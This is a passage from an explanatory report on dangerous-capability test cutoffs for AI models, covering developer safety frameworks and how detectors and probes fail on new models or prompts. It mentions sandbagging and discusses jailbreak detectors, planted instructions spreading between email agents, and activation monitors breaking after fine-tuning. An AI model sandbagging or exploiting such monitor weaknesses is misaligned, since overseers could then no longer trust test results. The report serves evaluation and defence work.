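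The control group averaged 25% and the Opus 4 group 63%, a ratio of 2.53. Although this was below the cutoff of 2.8, Anthropic decided it was too close to rule out the need for ASL-3. That was sensible with so few participants. Each average has a margin of 13 points. If that margin is the spread among about nine participants, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.6, and the range is wider if the margin is the uncertainty in the average. The upper cutoff could not have been reached in this trial, because with the control group at 25%, even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high.

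On two longer virology tasks, Anthropic treated a score below 50% as ruling out the capability, a score above 80% as evidence for it, and anything in between as a reason for more testing. Opus 4 scored 83% on one task and 72% on the other. Sonnet 4 scored 55% and 63.5%, so neither score ruled out the capability, and Anthropic had to rely on other evidence when it released Sonnet 4 without ASL-3 safeguards. A middle range suits a small test because some scores can't support a conclusion either way.

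Those virology scores count the best of five attempts. A model that succeeds on 20% of single attempts will succeed at least once in five tries 67% of the time, if the attempts are independent. For a set of questions on "creative biology", Anthropic used the average instead, because an attacker couldn't tell which of the model's answers was right. Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but would have scored 0.81 with the best of 30 attempts. Choosing between the best run and the average can change whether a model reaches a cutoff. When Opus 4 had to speed up the training of a small language model, its best run beat the expert solution's fourfold improvement, but its average was only threefold. Anthropic had set the cutoff for the average, so Opus 4 was below it.

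The creative-biology questions also show that two stand-ins for a measured human baseline can lead to different conclusions. Researchers at SecureBio, which wrote the questions, expected human experts to score about 10%, and Opus 4 scored far above that. But Anthropic had no measured baseline and was unsure where to set a passing score. It compared Opus 4 with Sonnet 3.7, which had scored 0.41, and took the similar result as weak evidence that little had changed. It didn't treat this as strong evidence against a dangerous capability, because a series of small increases can take models past an important threshold unnoticed.

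Anthropic compiled the scores from every version of each model that it had tested during training, so that it wouldn't overlook a capability if the final version scored lower than an earlier one. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer then decided, without a formula for combining the results, to give Opus 4 the stronger safeguards because they couldn't rule out that it needed them.

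### How OpenAI, Google and Amazon set their levels

In May, OpenAI (2026) introduced its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet laws in California and the EU. Under the framework, staff decide before testing what performance would indicate that a model may have reached a capability threshold. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score doesn't establish that it has. To decide whether it has, OpenAI also considers work by outside testers and experts, and makes what it calls a holistic judgement. It treats the best performance its staff can get from a model as a minimum estimate of what the model can do, since users may later find ways to get more.

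The thresholds are stated in words. One biological tier covers models that give novices "meaningful" help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. According to the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's older framework also names thresholds without detailing the tests. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting that framework in August.

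Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines "alert thresholds", which should flag a model if it might reach a critical level before the next full assessment. They can draw on expert opinion as well as test scores. The gap between the alert and the critical level has to cover progress between assessments. If scores rise by 3 points a month and assessments are four months apart, the alert has to be at least 12 points below the score of a model at the critical level, with some extra room for measurement error. But no one has observed that score, so the size of the gap is partly a guess.

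When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google investigates. If it decides the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a page on a site that tracks company policies. Moving the threshold can be reasonable, since an alert that every model triggers stops being useful, but it also makes the new threshold a post hoc cutoff. Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve subjective analysis.

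Amazon relies more on outside reviewers. Its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* defines critical thresholds as capabilities that could cause significant harm to the public if misused. A model crosses the weapons threshold if it gives expert-level, interactive instruction that lets a non-expert reliably produce and deploy a weapon. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) compares Nova Premier's scores with those of its predecessor, Nova Pro, but gives no numerical cutoff for the weapons tests. For example, Nova Premier scored 48% on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, up from Nova Pro's 34%.

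The security firm Nemesys Insights then gave Nova Premier 120 prompts, and three specialists scored each answer. They rated the direct answers at 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy but 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that was "necessary but not sufficient" for crossing the threshold. Another reviewer might have set the cutoff elsewhere based on the same scores, and the definition gives no way to tell which reviewer would be right.

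*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found similar vagueness across the industry. It graded 12 companies' frameworks against practices from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable". Vague wording lets a developer respond to evidence that a numerical cutoff would miss, as Anthropic did with the planning trial, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has relaxed its standard after seeing a score.

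### Cheap screens that trigger fuller tests

Full testing can take weeks of expert time, so a developer whose models are well behind the best ones may want a quicker way to check whether full testing is needed. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for this. The developer runs ordinary benchmarks and starts full testing as soon as a model reaches any one of the cutoffs. METR leaves the cutoffs blank for each developer to fill in, but says they should be well below the scores of human experts and of leading models from early 2024.

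The template lists reference scores to help developers set the cutoffs. Human experts scored 79% on the laboratory-protocol test and averaged 38.4% on BioLP-Bench, a harder test of the same kind without multiple-choice answers. Amazon's Nova Premier scored 48% and 23%, clearly below expert level on both tests if Amazon and METR's sources ran them in similar ways. Whether it would pass METR's screen depends on how far below the expert scores a developer sets the cutoffs.

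METR also asks developers to publish two numbers for each dangerous capability. An "early warning threshold" is a score below which the developer is confident that a model lacks the capability. A "hazardous capability indicator" is the developer's best estimate of what a model with the capability would score. The difference between them is the safety margin, and publishing both lets others argue about its size.

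Magic, a company that builds coding models, is one of the twelve developers listed in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Its policy requires the company to begin full testing for dangerous capabilities when one of its models passes 50% on a single benchmark, a set of programming problems called LiveCodeBench. In mid-2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 48.8% on problems from April to June of that year. Models have become much better at programming since then, so today's leading models would almost certainly pass 50%. The score also depends on which months' problems a developer uses, so the cutoff is precise only if the policy names the months.

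A trigger that every new model sets off is still safe, because the developer has to run the full tests each time. But it no longer saves work, and the developer may be tempted to raise it. Missing a dangerous model is more serious, because then nobody runs the full tests on that model.

When a model has to fail two tests in a row to count as safe, or has to set off two in a row to count as dangerous, the errors combine in opposite ways. A screen followed by a full test works the second way. If each catches 90% of dangerous models and their errors are independent, the two together catch:

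0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

So 19% of dangerous models get through, nearly twice as many as with the full test alone. The combined sensitivity would be 90% if the two tests always missed the same models, and 80% if they never missed the same ones. Poor prompting could make a model score low on both tests, which would push the figure towards 90%. A model trained specially on biological data might do badly on a general screen but very well on a full biology test, which would push it towards 80%. Under METR's template, any model with such training goes straight to full testing.

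Using two stages reduces false alarms. If each test wrongly flags 20% of harmless models, again with independent errors, both together flag only 4%. To miss fewer dangerous models, a developer can lower the screen's cutoff until it catches, say, 99% of them. The two stages together then catch 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The screen will send more harmless models on to full testing, but the full test can still clear them. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends erring toward more testing, since missing a harmful capability is worse than running an unnecessary test.

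METR's rule that any one benchmark can trigger full testing also helps. If two benchmarks each independently caught 90% of dangerous models, this rule would catch 99%. Anthropic used a stricter rule for four tests of practical biology, which counted a model as positive only if it reached human level on all four. Opus 4 reached human level on three but was well below it at interpreting figures, so the result was negative. If each of the four tests independently caught 90% of dangerous models, Anthropic's rule would catch only 66%.

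### A laboratory check on what the scores mean

All these cutoffs depend on an assumption about how test scores relate to what people can do with a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) is a rare outside check on that assumption. In this randomised laboratory trial, which CSIS cites, help from AI models made no significant difference to how many of the 153 novices completed a core set of biology tasks.

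By then, models had beaten the average expert on virology questions, and Anthropic's volunteers had written much better plans with Opus 4 than without it. The trial suggests that neither result shows that a model can help a novice complete the practical work. If a cutoff is judged by whether novices can complete laboratory work with a model's help, one set at the experts' average score on written questions probably gave false alarms for models of that generation.

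The trial was large for an experiment of this kind but could still have missed a real effect. Suppose 10% of novices would finish the tasks without a model and 20% would with one. With 153 people divided evenly between two groups, the difference would be statistically significant only about four times in ten. The models are also well over a year old, and people may have become better at using them.

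Laboratory trials differ from real attacks in other ways too. The Forum notes that organisers give participants a clear goal, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to find alone. They also use safe substitutes for the dangerous work, and a model might help more or less with the real work than with the substitutes. Trials cost too much to repeat for every new model, so the Forum suggests running them from time to time to measure the general level of risk.

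A trial in which models don't help novices provides, at most, negative cases. To estimate the sensitivity of written tests, evaluators would need a trial in which a model clearly helped novices, along with that model's scores on those tests from before the trial.

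## Why a cutoff can fail on a new model family

The corrections described so far assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. A developer can fix a cutoff in advance, check it on plenty of held-back cases, and find that its accuracy was not overestimated, yet still get bad results on the next model because that model comes from a different source.

The earlier example of two bell curves, with negative cases averaging 100 and positive cases 120, shows how a cutoff can fail. Suppose the developer keeps the cutoff at 110, but in a new group of cases every score is 10 points higher, or every score is 10 points lower, for reasons unrelated to what the test is meant to detect.

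| Scores on the new cases | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of cases flagged if 5% are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as before | 0.92 | 84% | 84% | 19% |
| 10 points higher | 0.92 | 98% | 50% | 52% |
| 10 points lower | 0.92 | 50% | 98% | 5% |

The AUC depends only on how the scores rank the cases, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it. A study that reports only the AUC on new cases therefore can't show whether the old cutoff still works. Moving the cutoff to 120 or 100 would bring both figures back to 84%, but the developer would have to know about the shift to make that change.

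For a rule-out test, a downward shift is much worse than an upward one. An upward shift makes the test flag half of the harmless cases, which wastes money but makes a negative result more trustworthy. A downward shift makes the test miss half of the positive cases, so a negative result only halves the odds of danger instead of dividing them by about five. The downward shift is also harder to notice, because the test flags about 5% of all cases when 5% are positive, so the flag rate looks correct.

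### Mammograms from a different machine

Medicine has good examples of both shifts, because doctors usually find out later who had the disease. Blum, Morant and colleagues ran a commercial AI system on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine (*AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, 2026). The system scores each mammogram from 0 to 100, and Youden's index gave a cutoff of 23 for all the machines together. Images from Philips machines scored about 10 points lower than the others, even after adjusting for differences such as age and breast density. At that cutoff, the system flagged 67 of the 74 cancers on Siemens machines (91%) but only 23 of the 35 on Philips machines (66%). Specificity was 77% on Siemens and 95% on Philips. An executive at the company that makes the system said most of its training images came from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines.

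Sensitivity on Philips rose to 77% with separate cutoffs of 37 for Siemens, 30 for GE and 16 for Philips. That figure is probably too high, because Blum and colleagues chose the cutoffs on the same mammograms they used to measure sensitivity. The system still did worse on Philips than on the other two, so the lower scores may be only part of the problem, but 35 cancers are too few to be sure.

The opposite shift happened in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) tested Google's mammography system at two screening services from late 2023, without letting it affect anyone's care. They had set the cutoffs using data from around 2016. The system would have recalled 11.3% of women at one service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human reader recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks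 they moved the cutoffs, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. The second rate was still well above their target of at most two percentage points more than the human reader.

The AUC, measured for each breast separately, was 0.98 on both the old and the new images, so it did not reveal the problem. Kelly and colleagues suspect several causes, including newer machines, a different mix of patients and changes in how the human readers worked. The machines are a plausible cause, because in the older data the system recalled 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic model and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor.

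Kelly and colleagues could reset the cutoff before they knew who had cancer because thousands of women had been screened and they knew roughly how many a screening service should recall. A company running a message filter could do something similar with a batch of harmless messages. But a developer testing a new AI model for a dangerous capability has only one case and one score. If the score is 112, the developer can't tell whether the model is dangerous or the test gives models in this family higher scores for the same capability.

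### What moves the scores, and which error follows

Scores can shift to a different scale because the measuring tool behaves differently on a new model. For example, a tool that reads internal activations may produce larger numbers on one architecture than on another. If the cutoff stays the same, higher scores cause false alarms and lower scores cause misses.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, found that four US health systems needed very different cutoffs to catch the same share of sepsis cases. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and all four systems predicted it with the second version of a model from the records company Epic. Catching 60% of cases took a cutoff of 14 at the University of Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases with Emory's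 cutoff. Each health system had more than a thousand sepsis cases, so small samples don't explain the difference. Each had also tuned the model on its own past patients, which made the four tuned models something like a model family.

**Test items in the training data.** A model that saw the questions in training scores higher than its ability justifies. If the cutoff comes from human experts, these inflated scores cause false alarms. If the cutoff comes from older models that had seen the questions, it is too high for a new model that hasn't, and the test may miss that model's dangerous capability.

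The way people choose test items can also lower some families' scores. *M-GATE* (2026), a language benchmark, uses items that had tricked models on a panel from five developers. On items chosen without a family's own panel member, grammar scores rose by 0.12 for Meta's models and by 0.07 for DeepSeek's and xAI's, on a scale with a maximum of 1. A developer that builds a hard test from questions its own models get wrong will similarly make those models look weaker than a rival's equally able ones. If the cutoff is based on the rival's scores, the test could miss a dangerous model from that developer.

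A cutoff can fail when evaluators elicit a new family's capabilities better or worse than they did for the models used to set it. Prompts and tools that evaluators have refined on one family may suit another badly, which lowers its scores and causes misses. Better elicitation measures a model's capabilities more accurately, but it can cause false alarms if the cutoff came from older models that evaluators tested less thoroughly.

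**A different mix of easy and hard cases.** Doctors call it a spectrum effect when a test's sensitivity or specificity changes with the kind of patient or the severity of the disease. Suppose the dangerous models used to set a cutoff of 110 averaged 120, but the next ones are only just dangerous and average 112. Sensitivity falls from 84% to 58%. The AUC also falls, to 0.80, so moving the cutoff can't restore the old accuracy. If instead the harmless models become more capable in general and score closer to the dangerous ones, false alarms increase.

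*A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases* (Elie and Coste, 2008) measured the effect for the cervical smear test in 1,781 French women. Among women attending routine screening, sensitivity was 70% and specificity 94%. Among women sent to a clinic because of an earlier abnormal smear, sensitivity was 93% and specificity 60%. Part of the difference arose because the people reading the smears normally knew the patient's history. When pathologists read the smears without that history, sensitivity and specificity were 75% and 92% in screening, and 89% and 77% in the clinics. Readers who expected disease seem to have called smears abnormal more readily, in effect using a lower cutoff.

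**The link between score and capability can change.** If developers train models to do well on exam questions and practical ability doesn't keep up, a written test will give false alarms. If models gain a practical ability that the test doesn't cover, the test will miss it. The mathematical model by Bova and colleagues shows how underestimation can grow when AI systems improve faster than their tests. In the earlier example, the tests had a detection rate of 0.5 up to level 6 and 0.1 above it. On average, they would underestimate a system at level 6 by 1.9 levels and one at level 10 by 4.6.

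The first version of Epic's sepsis model may have had this kind of problem. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) checked it on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. With a cutoff of 6, it flagged 18% of stays but missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.63, so no cutoff would have made it a good test. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* later pooled three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83.

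One possible reason is that the model used antibiotics as a predictor. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect an infection, so a high score could partly reflect their own suspicion. The two groups also defined sepsis differently, which explains some of the gap in AUC. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers says that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that it defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considers imprecise.

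Sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming on a test, lowers a model's score, so a dangerous model can fall below the cutoff and be missed. The models most able to sandbag may be the ones developers most need to catch.

### Twenty models, about five cases

Models in a family share a developer, a base model or much of their training data. Whatever raises or lowers one model's score will often do the same to its siblings, so if a test is wrong about one of them it is probably wrong about the others. Survey statisticians have a formula for this, known as the design effect. For n cases in equal groups of m, with a correlation of ρ between members of the same group:

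effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

If 20 models come from four families of five, with a correlation of 0.8 within each family, they count as 20 / (1 + 4 × 0.8), or about 4.8, independent cases. Adding more models from the same families hardly helps, since even an unlimited number would count as only five. Adding a fifth family of five models would raise the count to about 6.

Catching every dangerous model is weaker evidence that a test works when there are fewer independent models. The lower end of the exact 95% confidence interval for the test's sensitivity is 83% if it catches all of 20 independent dangerous models, but 48% if it catches all of five.

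The formula also assumes that different families are independent. If models from different families had a correlation of 0.3, the 20 models would provide only as much information as 2.3 independent cases.

The figure of 0.8 is invented, and nobody can measure the real one for dangerous-capability tests without a good number of models known to be dangerous. The nearest evidence is how often models make the same mistakes on ordinary questions. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) studied 17 models that answer questions about images and found that the correlation between two models' results was 0.67 within families and 0.53 between them. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to check product labels, found correlations of 0.53 within families and 0.34 between them. Results were more alike within families, but models from different families were still far from independent.

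Adding more models adds little independent information. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent ones. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, also found a value of about two, using 32 models. Differences in how hard the questions are for humans seem to explain little of this overlap. When Kohli shuffled each model's errors among questions on which people disagreed to a similar degree, the average correlation between models' errors fell from 0.39 to 0.06. Some questions may still be hard only for models.

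Models also often agree on the wrong answer. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that on one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend. If this trend continues, each new leading model will add less independent evidence than the last.

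A developer's name doesn't reliably show which family a model belongs to. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two models.

This evidence about cutoffs is only indirect, because two models can make the same mistakes on questions without the test being wrong about both. Similarity could even help, since a cutoff that works on today's models is more likely to work on a new one that closely resembles them. But a cutoff's success on many similar models is little evidence that it will work on an unusual one.

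Confidence intervals for a cutoff's accuracy should account for the grouping of models into families. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 703 pairs formed from only 38 models. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, so the paper's bootstrap resampled models instead of pairs. By the same reasoning, a developer estimating a cutoff's accuracy should resample whole families.

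### Leaving out a whole family

In leave-one-family-out validation, the developer chooses the cutoff using all families but one, tests it on the remaining family, and repeats this for each family. A random split usually doesn't test the cutoff on a new family, because it puts models from the same family on both sides. If a developer splits the 20 models randomly in half, the half used to choose the cutoff will include at least one model from each of the four families more than nine times out of ten.

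Suppose all 20 models, in four families of five, are dangerous, siblings have almost identical scores, and the developer sets the cutoff at the lowest score. Leaving out one model at a time gives a sensitivity of 95%. The test misses only the lowest-scoring model, and only narrowly, because its siblings keep the cutoff close to its score. Leaving out one family at a time gives 75%, because without the lowest-scoring family the cutoff rises to the next family's scores and the test misses all five models in the lowest family. The expected sensitivity for a fifth family from the same pool is 80%, since it has a one in five chance of scoring below the other four. Leaving out one family at a time therefore underestimates sensitivity by 5 percentage points here, while leaving out one model at a time overestimates it by 15.

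The held-out family also has to stay out of every other choice, including prompts and scoring rules. *Richness Is Not Evenness* (2026), a study of language models trained on their own output, did this for a detector that combines two measurements. For each of three families, the researchers used only the other two to choose one of 15 pairs of measurements and put the two measurements on a common scale. The average AUC on the held-out families was 0.935, which is good evidence that the detector can rank cases from a new family. But to find out whether a cutoff carries over, a developer needs the sensitivity and specificity at the old cutoff for each family, because an average could hide a failure in one of them.

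The study's 660 data points came from only three model families, so they provide only three tests of whether the cutoff transfers to a new family. Even if there were four families and the cutoff correctly flagged each one as a whole, the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of families it would catch would start at 40%.

Leaving out a family also doesn't test whether a cutoff will last. The families in a study may all be about the same age, while the next one will probably be more capable. A developer can test for this by choosing the cutoff on models released before a certain date and trying it on later ones. Kelly and colleagues' cutoffs gave reasonable recall rates on separate mammograms from around 2016, and the trouble appeared only with the newer ones. A split by date is closest to the problem developers face, but it requires knowing the later models' true status.

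## Measured transfer of detector cutoffs between models

Several studies from 2026 measured how well detectors work when the model changes or when people send it different prompts. Most of these detectors look for tampering, attack prompts or unsafe answers. Researchers can usually find out which models someone has altered and which prompts are attacks, so they can count a detector's misses. Nobody can yet count misses for most dangerous capabilities, so the studies are only indirect evidence about capability cutoffs. They show how a cutoff can fail on new cases, but not how often a cutoff for biological or cyber ability will fail.

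### Two cutoffs set on fourteen models

Messenger's August 2026 study gives enough detail to trace each error. Its tool looks for missing or damaged safety training by giving a model pairs of similar prompts, one harmful and one harmless, and measuring the gap between the model's internal responses to the two kinds in standard deviations (σ). Safety training usually widens the gap, so a low score is the warning sign. Messenger set cutoffs at 3.5σ and 2.0σ, using midpoints between groups of the 14 models. A model passes above 3.5σ, gets a warning between the two cutoffs and counts as critical below 2.0σ.

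Messenger expected models with ordinary safety training to pass, models edited to remove their refusals to get a warning, and base models and "uncensored" versions to be rated critical. As a separate check, Messenger gave every model 20 harmful requests and recorded how often it complied.

| Models | Expected verdict | Score (σ) | Compliance with harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six safety-trained models | Pass | 4.55 to 8.37 | 5% to 57% |
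| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Pass | 1.39 | 95% |
| Edited Llama 3.1 8B | Warning | 3.33 | 93% |
| Edited Gemma 2 9B | Warning | 4.54 | 100% |
| DarkIdol, an uncensored Llama | Critical | 5.45 | 97% |
| Two uncensored Dolphin models | Critical | 1.32 and 1.38 | 95% and 82% |
| Two base Llama models | Critical | 0.48 and 0.69 | 88% and 75% |

With the original cutoffs, 11 of the 14 models get the expected verdict. In Messenger's leave-one-out check, the number fell only to 10 (71%), but the upper cutoff ranged from 2.97σ to 4.55σ depending on which model was left out. Nine of the 14 models would pass at the lower value, and six or seven at the higher one. A graph in the paper shows 100% accuracy on the same models for any upper cutoff from 3.5σ to 4.5σ, which doesn't match the scores in the paper's table.

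Two of the four leave-one-out errors are arguably labeling errors. Mistral-7B-Instruct was labeled a pass but classified as critical, which seems right because it complied with 95% of the harmful requests. The edited Llama was labeled a warning but also classified as critical. Holding it out left only the edited Gemma, at 4.54σ, in the warning group, which probably raised the lower cutoff above the Llama's 3.33σ. The critical verdict is still easy to defend, since the edited Llama complied with 93% of the requests.

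The other two errors are real misses, and moving the cutoff would hardly help. The edited Gemma complied with every request, yet it scored only 0.01σ below a sound Llama model. DarkIdol scored higher than four of the six sound models, so a cutoff high enough to catch it would also flag those four. Messenger also measured DarkIdol at other layers, and the score never fell below 4.01σ.

A second check compares a suspect model with a clean copy of the original. The model fails if the similarity between its internal "direction" for harmful content and the original's is below 0.8, or if its score has changed by more than 20%. The edited Gemma passes, with an average similarity of 0.83 and a change of about 15%. Messenger still counts it as caught because the similarity fell as low as 0.70 at some layers. Checking individual layers may be a better rule, but Messenger applied it after seeing the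 result.

The tool's sensitivity depends on the reference standard. Going by the labels, the tool flagged five of the seven base or altered models, with an exact 95% interval of 29% to 96%. If a positive case is instead any model that complied with at least 75% of the requests, the tool flagged six of eight, with an interval of 35% to 97%. The 75% cutoff was chosen post hoc and placed in a gap in the data. Both intervals are too wide to be much use for deciding whether to rely on the tool.

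Leaving out one model at a time also provides little evidence about new families, because nine of the 14 models derive from Llama. The only altered model from another family was the edited Gemma, and the tool missed it.

The scores, each from 16 pairs of prompts, are also noisy. When Messenger resampled the pairs, the typical 95% interval was 3.4σ wide, more than twice the distance between the two cutoffs. Messenger recommends reporting the lower end of the interval instead of the score. If the cutoff stayed at 3.5σ, this would flag all seven base or altered models, but also five of the seven safety-trained ones. Anyone who changes how the score is calculated therefore has to set the cutoff again.

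### The same models with new prompts

A cutoff can fail even if the model stays the same. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AUROC*, tested five jailbreak detectors on four chat models. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get around a model's safety training. For each of the 20 combinations, they set the cutoff to flag 5% of 200 curated harmless prompts. They then ran the detectors on 500 harmless prompts that people had sent to chatbots, and the false-positive rate was above 5% in 19 of the 20 combinations.

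When a cutoff is set on only 200 prompts, some overshoot of the target false-positive rate is normal. Tehabsim and colleagues calculate that chance could raise the observed rate to about 9%, but most combinations exceeded that. On a second set of real prompts, the MTK detector had false-positive rates between 12% and 27%. The rate was lower when the researchers set MTK's cutoff on an equally small sample of real prompts, so the main problem was the source of the 200 prompts.

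They then set the cutoffs again using about 1,000 real prompts. MTK's false-positive rate on other real prompts fell to 3.2–5.4%, about as close to 5% as samples of this size allow. But its average sensitivity over 12 kinds of attack also fell, from 97% to 57% on Llama 2 and from 93% to 74% on Llama 3. The old cutoffs had caught more attacks only because they flagged 24% of real users' harmless prompts on Llama 2 and 12% on Llama 3.

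Results vary widely even within these averages. The table shows how well MTK detected one kind of attack after the researchers set its cutoff separately for each model.

| Model | AUC | Sensitivity at a false-positive rate of about 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 0.94 | 11% |
| Llama 3 | 0.92 | 0.2% |
| Mistral | 0.98 | 100% |
| Vicuna | 0.85 | 3% |

All 500 prompts of this kind contain the same underlying request, so they are close to a single case. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built 850 more prompts from different requests and got almost the same four results.

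On Llama 2, raising the false-positive rate from 5.4% to 7.6% would increase sensitivity to this attack from 11% to 100%, so nearly all of the attack prompts must have scored within a narrow band just below the cutoff. The AUC of 0.94 does not show this clustering.

The 100% sensitivity on Mistral is partly luck. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of example prompts selected using a random seed. Over 50 seeds, its median sensitivity to this attack on Mistral was 30%. The seeds in MTK's released settings ranked first or second out of about 50 by average AUC on all four models. Tehabsim and colleagues don't speculate about why, but results from a top-ranked seed will probably look better than results from a new one.

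New prompts caused a larger failure in Xiao's *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026). The study's detector flags replies by an AI email assistant that closely resemble an email the assistant has read, and is meant to stop planted instructions from spreading from one AI agent to the next. Xiao set a separate cutoff for each of two models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, using 192 legitimate replies per model and a rule, fixed in advance, that allowed at most three false alarms. Neither model had any false alarms on those replies, but on 192 replies per model to new request templates, there were 15 for Luna (8%) and 69 for Sol (36%).

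Xiao's rule would keep the true false-positive rate below about 4% in 19 samples out of 20 if the replies were independent, but each set of 192 replies came from only 24 templates. Counting each template as one case raises that limit to roughly 12%, so Luna's 8% could be due to chance, while Sol's 36% almost certainly isn't. The templates and email format changed together, so the experiment can't show which caused the false alarms. In an earlier experiment that reused the same templates, the recalibrated detector raised no false alarms.

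The models probably differ because Sol more often reused the text of emails when asked. Half of the legitimate requests asked the assistant to quote an email or reuse its text. Sol did this in full 93 times out of 96 and Luna only 30 times, so Sol's replies looked more like the emails. A model that follows instructions better can therefore set off more false alarms without being more dangerous.

At the stricter, recalibrated cutoff, the detector also missed almost all of Luna's positive cases. Xiao counted a reply as a positive case if the next two agents in a chain both carried out the planted instruction. Luna produced 19 of these. The detector caught 11 at its default cutoff, but it also flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate replies. It caught only one positive case at the recalibrated cutoff. Sol produced no positive cases, so the detector's sensitivity on Sol is unknown.

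### The same prompts with an updated model

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) describes the opposite experiment, which kept the prompts the same and changed the model. The detectors were probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Duan trained them on two open models to recognise four things, such as harmful requests and personal information, using up to 1,000 labelled examples for each and holding back 30% for testing. Duan then froze the probes and tested them on updated versions of the same models. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUC of at least 0.05.

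Compressing a model by storing its numbers less precisely caused large drops in only 2% of 840 comparisons. Fine-tuning, which trains the model further on new examples, caused large drops in 43% to 54% of comparisons, depending on the method, and left about one probe in seven with an AUC below 0.70. Across all the updates, probes for personal information had large drops in 57% of comparisons, while probes for whether a model should refuse a request had them in only 8%.

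The study's 2,520 comparisons involve only two original models, and two of the fine-tuning methods broke almost exactly the same probes. They are good evidence that fine-tuning can break a probe, but the percentages might be quite different for other models.

Duan also found that, at a fixed false-positive rate of 5%, sensitivity fell by a median of 9 percentage points for the harmful-request probes and 14 for the personal-information probes. Because a third of the comparisons involved compression, the typical loss after fine-tuning was probably larger. Keeping the false-positive rate fixed requires a new cutoff for each updated model, so these losses remain even after recalibration. If a developer kept the old cutoff, the false-positive rate could change as well.

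Duan found a promising repair that needs no labels. The developer runs the old and new versions of a model on the same prompts, fits a formula that maps the new version's internal activity to the old version's, and applies the frozen probe to the result. In a smaller experiment with 216 comparisons, this repaired all 111 probes that needed it. The standard was lenient, because a probe counted as repaired if it regained half of its lost AUC or got back above 0.70, but the best results for personal information nearly matched the original AUC of 0.855. Duan measured the repairs by AUC, so a developer would still have to check whether the old cutoff works.

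Duan also tried to predict which probes would fail, so that developers could check those first. For new types of update or probe, the predictions beat simple averages by a margin set in advance, but they fell short of that margin for new models. The study had only two models, so each prediction about a new model relied on data from one other.

### Moving a probe to a different model

A probe trained on one model normally doesn't work on another, because no two models arrange their internal activity in the same way. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, address this by describing each new example by how similar it is to several hundred shared examples. If these similarities match in two models, a probe trained on one can work on the other. The new model has to process the shared examples once, but nobody has to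 label anything or retrain the probe.

The researchers held out each model in turn and chose a probe using only data from the others. On average, the probes kept at least 85% of the amount by which their AUC exceeded chance (0.5). Sensitivity can still fall a lot. On one set of safety prompts, the AUC fell from 0.95 to 0.86. If the scores followed two bell curves of equal width, sensitivity at a 10% false-positive rate would fall from about 85% to 61%. Bakker and Louizos report larger losses in sensitivity at that rate than in AUC.

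They then tried the probes on three model families that had played no part in choosing them, a harder and more useful test. Probes that predicted the right answers to trivia questions did at least as well there as on the original models. On the safety prompts, the AUC was 0.79, 0.63 and 0.58. These figures are imprecise because at most 5% of the new models' answers were unsafe, as judged by another AI model, Llama Guard.

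The transferred probe did little better than chance at predicting whether OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B would solve a maths problem, with an AUC of 0.52. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.79, so the information was present in the model but the transferred probe did not detect it. A developer without labelled examples from GPT-OSS would have had no direct way to discover this failure.

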